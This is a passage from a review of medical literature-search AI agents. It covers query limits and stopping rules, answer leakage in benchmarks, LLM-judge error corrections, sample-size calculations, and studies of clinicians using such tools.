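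Few medical studies have tested early stopping. *MedAstra* (2026), which searches from spoken medical questions, reports that a second round raised its score by 2.9 points, while a third added only 0.2 points and took another 0.78 seconds. Its early-stopping version scored 0.1 points lower than two fixed rounds and was a quarter of a second faster. The time saving is uncertain because the original stopping code is unavailable and the current code checks the stopping threshold only after the model has written its second-round answer.

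#### Different limits for different cases

DEEPMED's training penalizes long searches less on questions that the model often gets wrong. In practice, an agent has no record of past attempts at a new case, and She and colleagues' results suggest that its confidence is a poor substitute for one. A program could instead set the limit using facts known before the search starts. For example, it might allow five queries for a question about standard treatment and 25 for a patient whom several specialists have failed to diagnose. The limit for each type of case would need to be tested separately.

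### Making the agent take stock

Harness-Search puts a limit inside the limit. After five searches in a row, the program blocks every action except updating a list of useful documents. The agent must then either choose a new direction or propose to stop. Its designers tested different intervals on BrowseComp-Plus, the question set that Liu and Zhu also used, with an overall limit of 40 turns:

| Searches before taking stock | Relevant documents kept | Documents directly supporting the answer kept | Average time |
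|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 54.3% | 35 s |
| 3 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 51 s |
| 5 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 52 s |
| 10 | 53.9% | 58.9% | 64 s |
| No limit | 35.4% | 60.9% | 68 s |

Without forced pauses, the agent kept far fewer of the relevant documents, apparently because it put off updating its list until it ran out of turns. But it kept about the same share of the documents that directly support the answer. The other relevant documents might still matter for a diagnosis, since they could include papers on other possible diseases.

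The exact number of searches allowed between pauses probably doesn't matter much. In three runs with different random seeds, the same system kept 55.0%, 57.8% and 61.5% of the relevant documents, a wider spread than the differences between pausing every three, five or ten searches. Each "search" can contain up to five queries, so an agent that pauses every five searches could make 25 queries before its first pause.

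Results again levelled off as the overall turn limit rose. The agent kept 44.7% of the relevant documents with 10 turns, 54.7% with 20, 57.8% with 40 and 56.2% with 80, while the average time rose from 27 to 72 seconds. The designers used these results to choose limits of 40 turns and five searches, then used the same questions for one of their main comparisons with other systems. The procedure above needs a second set of cases to avoid this overlap.

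### Saving queries for rival diagnoses

A program could also reserve some queries to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis. With a limit of 25, it might let the agent use the first 20 freely and require it to use the last five to test that diagnosis. This addresses premature closure more directly than raising the limit does.

An embedding search for "evidence against sarcoidosis" will mostly return papers about sarcoidosis. A better query would name a rival diagnosis, such as lymphoma with high blood calcium, or a finding that sarcoidosis doesn't explain.

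*Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) comes close to testing this. In its system, one agent answers a medical question and another, the Challenger, looks for a gap in the reasoning. Accuracy was 23.4% without retrieval and 23.7% when the system searched before reasoning. It was 24.4% when the system searched after a first answer without using the Challenger's objection, and 26.3% when the objection guided the search. The differences are small, but they favor basing the search on a gap in the answer rather than on the question.

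That experiment didn't reserve a share of a query limit, and a gap in the reasoning isn't always a rival diagnosis, so five queries is only a starting point. A team should compare it with letting the agent use all 25 freely. Forced actions can be wasted. When Li and Zhao made an agent open more papers, its score stayed the same.

### What happens at the limit

Many programs instruct the agent to answer as soon as it reaches the limit. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent search a pregnant patient's records for up to 20 turns and then instructs it to submit its final answer. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), the agent can request examinations, tests and parts of a patient's history for ten rounds, and is then told to stop and name one of 19 diagnoses. Both agents search patient data rather than the literature, but designers of a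 literature agent must also decide what happens when it reaches the limit.

Forcing an agent to answer when it reaches its query limit makes sense in a benchmark, where every case has a correct option and a missing answer scores nothing. In a clinic, a forced answer doesn't show whether the search found enough evidence or ran out of queries. Xiang and colleagues used a stricter rule when they built their benchmark. An agent checked each draft question against the patient's records and had to fail any question it couldn't finish checking within its tool budget.

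Agents that reach the limit may also give the least trustworthy answers. In Schwethelm and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted about seven tool calls per case and diagnosed 87.9% correctly. The tiny Qwen3.5 2B attempted about nine and diagnosed 51.3% correctly, and almost a third of its requests were repeats or exceeded a limit. The number of calls also depends on the model's settings. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cut its calls from 7.2 to 3.7, and its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.2%. A team should therefore retest its limit whenever it changes the model or its settings.

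The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) can stop when it decides either that the evidence is sufficient or that the question can't be reliably answered. The same model makes both decisions and can get either wrong, but the second option gives it an alternative to guessing.

When the evidence doesn't settle a differential diagnosis, the agent can still rank the possibilities, but it should state that the diagnosis is not established, name the findings that remain unexplained and suggest the test most likely to distinguish the leading candidates. The program should add that the search ended at its limit, because the model may not mention it. The program should also switch off the literature tool before the last turn, so that the agent has a turn left to write its answer. In Gumus's test, many runs used up their messages and never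 submitted an answer.

In Harness-Search, a second model checks whether the documents support an answer before the agent may stop. If the agent runs out of turns, the program returns the documents without that check, even though these searches are the most likely to be incomplete. Other designers could avoid this weakness.

Searching again after a failed check often doesn't help either. In 1,667 of the rejections, the agent had not found all the documents that directly support the answer. Further searching turned up at least one of them in only 347 cases, about a fifth. An agent that fails such a check at its limit should usually report what is missing instead of receiving more queries.

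## How can a test show that searching produced the result?

A test can show that searching produced a result only if it compares versions of an agent that are identical except for the search. Even then, the result can mislead if the agent finds the answer key, the judge makes mistakes, or the test has too few cases.

### Changing only the search

*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) first described Dr. CaBot, and the current version of the paper compares it with plain o3. CaBot differs from plain o3 in its literature tool, instructions, old cases and answer format. On the differential-diagnosis task, o3 fills in a list of ten diagnoses, while CaBot writes a free-text discussion from which another model extracts up to ten. Any of these differences could raise or lower the score.

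To isolate the search, a team would keep the model, cases, instructions, examples and answer format the same and change only the tool:

| Version | Literature tool | What a comparison with the full agent measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Up to 25 queries | – |
| Lower limits | Up to 3, 5 or 10 queries | The value of the later queries |
| No search | Off | Searching plus the extra reasoning that comes with it |
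| No search, equal effort | Off, with the same number of tokens to spend | The value of the searching itself |

To keep effort equal, the program could prompt the no-search version to re-examine its list whenever the full agent would have searched. *ClinSeekAgent* used the same reasoning budget in both of its modes, but it compared searching a hospital record with reading a prepared selection from a record.

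Leaving the search tool on but having it return useless passages is a poor substitute for switching it off. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six general-purpose models after removing every document that supported the right answer from the search tool. The models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without any tools. Using the lower figure as the baseline would make searching look far more valuable than it is.

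Among medical studies, the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of search, because one step gave GPT-5.4 access to outside sources without changing the prompt. But those sources included gene databases as well as PubMed, and nothing suggests that the versions with and without access used similar amounts of computing.

Another method is to remove one source at a time. In *HeartAgent* (2026), a cardiology system, removing web access lowered top-3 accuracy by an average of 3.6%, compared with 9.5% for removing a curated knowledge base. If two sources contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, so such figures can understate what each source could contribute alone.

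A test can also have a person answer the questions instead of a model. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, a later version of the study by Wind and colleagues, a radiologist's score on the 104 questions rose from 51% to 68% with the help of the system's reports. The reports evidently contained useful information, but the whole gain can't be attributed to the search, because the radiologist had already answered the same questions once and the reports included a model's analysis of each option.

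A test needs a controlled comparison, because search logs alone can't show that searching produced the result. Liu and Zhu found that agents almost never answered correctly without retrieving a decisive document, but they acknowledge that an agent may find the document because it already suspects the answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved.

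### When the agent finds the answer key

Leakage occurs when the answers to a test reach the model by a route that wouldn't exist for a new patient. If the model saw a published case in training, it may solve the case from memory with or without searching, which makes searching look less useful because there are fewer mistakes to correct. If the agent retrieves the answer during the test, searching looks more useful than it is.

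Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents retrieve the answers to medical test questions. Their main agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available model that searches the web. They counted an answer as leaked if a page the agent opened contained the exact question together with its answer:

| Question set | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
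|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273 questions) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects (544) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA (2,089) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA (2,450) | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Medbullets (298) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry (149) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |

On MedQA, the agent's working answer was right 7.7% of the time before it found a leaked answer and 89.7% immediately afterwards. The first figure is too low because turns without any answer counted as wrong.

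However, leaks explain only part of the gain from searching. On MedXpertQA, they affected 23 questions, so they explain at most one of the 12 points gained. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent still scored about 85% on the questions with no detected leak. The paper puts the inflation at up to 4%, but that figure seems to come from the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent found only three leaked answers. The true leakage rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the detector caught 83% of the leaks in a sample that people had checked.

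A high leakage rate can have little effect on the score. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

An agent limited to scientific papers can still find leaked answers if the test questions come from the sources it searches. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 78% according to the paper's main text and 65% according to its appendix.

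Dr. CaBot's test cases and its search library both draw on the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Buckley and colleagues therefore remove each test case from the search results by its digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a single publication. They also never use a case as an example when Dr. CaBot is answering that same case. To check for memorization, they compare each model's scores on cases published before and after the end of its training data (May 31, 2024, for o3).

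Removing one DOI leaves other papers about the same patient in place. These might include a commentary on the case, a report by the patient's doctors in another journal, or a later review that describes the case. An embedding search could easily return these papers because they describe the same findings. The risk is smaller for letters, many of which have no abstract for CaBot to search.

Hiding everything published after the case would close most of these gaps. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested a date limit on general question sets in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Agents from the search company Perplexity scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam when they could use only pages from before its release, which suggests that later copies and commentary had helped them. The date filter relied on information supplied with each page, so it may have let some later pages through. The agents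 also found a copy of the exam with its answers on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which would change the overall score by half a point at most.

The check for memorization is limited by a lack of recent cases. CaBot's 377 differential-diagnosis cases run from January 2015 to February 2025. If they are spread evenly, only about 28 appeared after o3's training data ends. With 28 cases, a score of 84% has a 95% interval of roughly ±14 points, so the check could easily miss a ten-point advantage on older cases.

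Neither safeguard helps if the case description hints at the diagnosis. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* points out that doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, and their wording may foreshadow it. A fixed library at least gives every version the same material to search. Chen (2026) recommends one for general search tests, because web pages change and commercial search engines don't disclose how they rank results.

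### When a model grades the answers

Grading thousands of diagnoses by hand is slow, so many teams have a language model do it. CaBot's judge, GPT-4.1, checks whether the correct diagnosis is in the differential, the list of possible diagnoses. It agreed with physicians on 86% of 1,467 differentials from earlier studies, so its judgment differed from theirs on about one in seven.

The effect of these errors depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

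```
observed score = accuracy × sensitivity
                 + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)
```

Suppose both rates are 86%, and searching raises true accuracy from 60% to 65%. The observed scores would be 57.2% and 60.8%, so the test would show a gain of 3.6 points instead of 5. Errors that affect both versions equally make a real difference between them look smaller, but don't create a difference where there is none.

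The comparison becomes biased when the judge treats the two versions differently. Suppose searching makes no difference and both versions are right 60% of the time. If the judge rejects 86% of the plain model's wrong answers but only 80% of the searching agent's, perhaps because the agent's answers are more detailed, the agent will appear to lead by 2.4 points. A similar bias could arise when a model extracts diagnoses from CaBot's free text, since extraction mistakes affect only CaBot's score.

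*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a score for the judge's errors. People grade a sample of the same answers, and the team uses their verdicts to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then adjusts the score. The confidence interval has to reflect the uncertainty in both the test and the human-graded sample. Detecting bias between versions requires human-graded answers from each version.

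*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that the correction can be unstable with a poor judge, even when there is no clear sign that the judge treats the two models differently. Adding test cases narrows the interval around a biased estimate but doesn't remove the bias. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial.

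Nguyen and colleagues always used a judge from a different model family, because models can favor their own family's output, and they also scored every case by exact match on a disease identifier. On LIRICAL, GPT-5.4 alone got 130 cases right by the judge's scoring and 127 by exact match, while the full system got 217 and 207. The gain was therefore 87 cases by the judge's scoring and 80 by exact match, so it is unlikely that the judge created it.

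Human grading is also imperfect. Two physicians independently scored 240 of the study's outputs from 0 to 5. They disagreed on 66, and a third physician decided those scores.

### How many cases a test needs

Here is an illustration with 377 cases, the number in CaBot's differential-diagnosis test. Suppose searching corrects 10% of cases and spoils 5%, for a net gain of five points. Because both versions answer the same cases, the uncertainty depends on how many outcomes change:

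```
95% interval = ±1.96 × √[(corrected + spoiled − gain²) / cases]
             = ±1.96 × √[(0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 377]
             = ±0.039, or 3.9 percentage points
```

The interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If each version had answered a different set of 377 cases and they had scored 60% and 65%, the interval would be about ±6.9 points and would include zero.

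Even with the same cases, the test is rather small. If the true gain is five points, it has only about a 70% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, with 8% of cases corrected and 6% spoiled, a team would need about 2,700 cases.

Judge errors make the problem worse. If the judge is wrong 14% of the time and its errors in the two versions are unrelated, the expected result with 377 cases is a gain of 3.6 points, with an interval of about ±5.7 points. In practice, the judge will often make the same mistake on both versions of a case, so the effect should be smaller.

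Models also give different answers when they repeat a case, so some answers would change from right to wrong, or the reverse, without any change to the search. A team can measure this by running the full agent twice on every case and counting the changes.

### What a paper should report

Papers should report how many queries the agent was allowed and how many it used, how often the limit ended the search, and the results at several limits, including zero.

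The number of cases that searching corrected and the number it spoiled are more informative than the net change. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a test of general questions about images, searching corrected 33 of a model's errors and introduced 28 new ones, for a net gain of five answers out of 252. Only about two of the 1,623 searches and 19 of the 334 page visits produced useful evidence, so chance may explain much of the change in both directions. A doctor would want to know which cases searching spoiled, especially if the agent dropped an urgent diagnosis that the model had listed without searching.

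Papers should also report how often citations support the claims attached to them. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's statements were accurate 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. Publishing full search logs, as Han and colleagues did, lets other researchers check the citations and look for leaked answers that the original team missed.

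## What do tests with clinicians show?

Clinicians can test a search assistant by rating its answers or by using it to make decisions. The results can differ, because a doctor may rate an answer highly and still be misled by it. Physicians only rated Dr. CaBot's discussions, and the DeepRare study compared the system with specialists instead of having them use it, so neither study shows whether doctors make better decisions with such a tool. In the studies that do test this, doctors usually score higher with an AI assistant, but none of these studies isolates the effect of the literature search or tracks patient outcomes.

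### Ratings of the answers

Most of the ratings concern OpenEvidence, a commercial assistant that searches the medical literature and answers clinicians' questions with references. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model, retrieval-augmented generation* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), nine clinicians judged answers to 50 questions. OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of the questions, compared with 2% to 10% for the general models of the time.

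ChatRWD, which runs new analyses of patient records, scored highest, at 58%. Several authors worked for its maker, Atropos Health. According to the preprint, *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), the three authors who selected the questions also ran them through ChatRWD. Some questions came from clinicians who had asked for more evidence, so published papers may have answered fewer of them than usual. The models are also long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current tools.

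By 2026, general models were outperforming clinical tools in some of these comparisons. In June, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (part of a widely used clinical reference), against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the systems answered 500 questions from two public sets, HealthBench and MedQA, and three AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers worried that the general models had trained on the public questions, so the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 scored each answer to these questions for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better than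 the clinical tools on all three sets.

Both companies objected. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool, and that it had refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate criticized the small number of questions and the lack of a clinical standard for the right answers. The team published only a sample of the questions, so others can't fully check them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that the scoring would favor general models because they write more fluently, but considered the physicians' ratings one of the most compelling parts of the study.

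Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the opposite result:

| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A hospital's ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
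| Method | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers side by side |
| Raters matched to questions by specialty | Not reported | Yes |
| Higher ratings | General models | OpenEvidence |

In Feng's study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to the general models on all five scales. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Physicians rated it more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and no different in about 40%. The general models could also search the web, so the study compared search systems and did not test the effect of searching itself.

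Each study took its real questions from users of one of the competing products, and that type of product won both times. Doctors may ask the two types of product different questions. On HealthBench questions, which came from neither product's users, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points.

OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the authors had no affiliation with the company and analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed, 149 completed the evaluation. Familiarity with the product explains only part of the preference. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also rated it more accurate, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among users.

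The ratings reflect physicians' impressions more than checking. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without their citations, yet they gave OpenEvidence its largest lead, 38.8 points, for the quality of its sources. They could judge the sources only from the wording, such as whether an answer named a guideline. They took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, which is little time to read two answers and rate them on five scales, let alone look up a reference.

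*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and a program compared each system's advice with those ratings, which left less room for subjective impressions. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

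Four clinical search tools made the fewest harmful errors and, as a group, outscored the four best general models. A prompt that encouraged complete answers raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the clinical tools, which still scored higher. Part of the difference between products therefore comes from their instructions rather than from what they retrieve.

OpenEvidence may also work better for American doctors than for others. In *Promise or Precaution* (2026), 11 clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Results from searches in the United States agreed more closely with management guidelines. However, the clinicians were the study's own authors, and they made only 80 evaluations.

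Adam Rodman, a senior author on the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. His practice fits the benchmark results, in which retrieval helped most with questions about what the literature contains.

### Diagnosing with a search agent

Zheng and colleagues tested whether Deep-DxSearch helps doctors diagnose patients. Three physicians, with six to more than ten years of experience, diagnosed 150 cases. They were right 45.6% of the time unaided, 60.9% with the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. On the 50 cases from Xinhua Hospital, which was not used as a source of training data, the agent's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 was about the same, at 8.6 percentage points.

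The percentages fit 450 diagnoses in each condition, so each physician apparently diagnosed every case three times. The team randomized the order of assistance, which spreads the benefit of having seen a case before across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

The larger problem is that three physicians can't represent doctors in general. Suppose the benefit of the agent varies between doctors with a standard deviation (SD) of five percentage points. The 95% interval for the average benefit would be:

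```
average gain ± 4.30 × SD / √3 = average gain ± 12.4 points
```

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because a sample of three doctors gives a poor estimate of how much doctors vary. On that assumption, the gain over working unaided would be between 11 and 36 points, and the 8.2-point advantage over DeepSeek-R1 could be anything from a loss of four points to a gain of 21. Adding cases would do little to narrow these intervals, but testing 46 doctors with the same spread would reduce the uncertainty to about plus or minus 1.5 points.

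The physicians rated Deep-DxSearch higher than DeepSeek-R1 for transparent reasoning (4.2 against 3.3 out of 5) and clinical usefulness (4.5 against 3.2), but lower for time efficiency (2.0 against 4.0). The paper attributes the low score to the time needed to review the evidence. But its scoring guide gives a low score if the system takes more than 30 seconds to respond and a high one if it takes less than 20. Since Deep-DxSearch averaged 32 seconds per case in a separate measurement, its low score may mostly reflect the wait for a response. A lower query limit could shorten that wait, but wouldn't necessarily reduce the time physicians spend reviewing the evidence.

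### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

A larger study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested CORA, a dermatology agent that searches for up to three rounds, stopping early if it judges its evidence sufficient. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

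Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the agent's answers and citations. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. All but nine physicians improved, and one of those nine did worse. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question again. It also can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the agent's answer.

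The query limit also affected which questions the physicians saw. CORA rated its evidence as sufficient within three rounds for only 45.5% of the questions in the full set, and the team drew the physicians' questions from those. The physicians therefore never saw an answer from a search that had run out of rounds, when they would have most reason to be cautious. Chanda and colleagues didn't test other limits.

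The most useful results come from the cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Physician found at least one citation supportive | Physician found no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

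When a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A supportive citation was weak evidence that CORA was right. When physicians and CORA disagreed, physicians found at least one supportive citation 71% of the time if CORA was right and 48% if it was wrong.

This doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The numbers are also small. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the question by pairing right and wrong answers with supporting, merely related, contradictory or no passages. In the meantime, an agent could distinguish a passage that establishes its answer from one that only covers the same disease.

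#### Do doctors open the citations?

CORA's physicians had to rate every cited passage before they could continue, and the program displayed each passage with the relevant sentences highlighted. In ordinary use, a doctor has to decide to open a reference and then find the relevant part. None of the studies described here measured how often doctors do that without being asked. Makers of these tools could check their usage logs, but a click wouldn't show whether the doctor read the paper or noticed that it didn't support the answer.

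### Randomized trials

The NOHARM study also included a randomized trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources without AI, a GPT-5.4 chat window, and any tool they liked, including clinical search products. The plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources.

The trial doesn't show whether searching the literature was responsible. Physicians in the third condition chose their own tools, and those who chose a search product may have differed from those who didn't. A later analysis found better performance with only some of the tools. Many physicians also made little use of the AI they had. Those who used it scored much higher than those who didn't, but physicians chose whether to use it, so that comparison isn't randomized either.

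Even with GPT-5.4's help, the physicians scored below the best models working alone, partly because they left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI as they had used it. However, the checklist may favor AI-style plans, because eight language models supplied its possible actions and the grading program often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor who writes a short plan and expects a colleague to fill in the routine steps would lose points.

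A smaller trial, sponsored by Montefiore Medical Center in New York, addresses the choice of tool more directly by comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-4 among internal medicine physicians. According to Veeva, a directory of clinical trials, each participant uses one of the tools in a single 90-minute session to solve cases based on real patients, and scorers who don't know which tool the participant used grade the answers. The trial planned for 56 participants and enrolled 41. Tundra Space's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines* lists the trial as finished in December 2025 but gives no results as of its last update in August 2026. With about 20 physicians per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

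Another registered study, also listed by Veeva, is closer to ordinary care. Medical residents use OpenEvidence during their clinical work and also check each question with a standard reference tool. The study assesses whether the resulting decisions are clinically appropriate. The double-checking protects patients but makes it harder to tell what the residents would have done with OpenEvidence alone.

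None of these trials measures whether patients recover faster, suffer fewer complications or live longer. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence to claim that any of these systems" will improve patient outcomes. Rodman replied that doctors don't necessarily expect a reference work to improve outcomes. His point is reasonable for a tool that looks up drug doses, but less so for an agent that proposes diagnoses, because a wrong suggestion can lead directly to the wrong treatment.

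A trial of patient outcomes would have to be large. If 2% of patients suffered serious harm from a diagnostic error and a search agent lowered that to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more if it assigned the agent to doctors or clinics instead of individual patients, because patients who share a doctor or clinic tend to have similar results.
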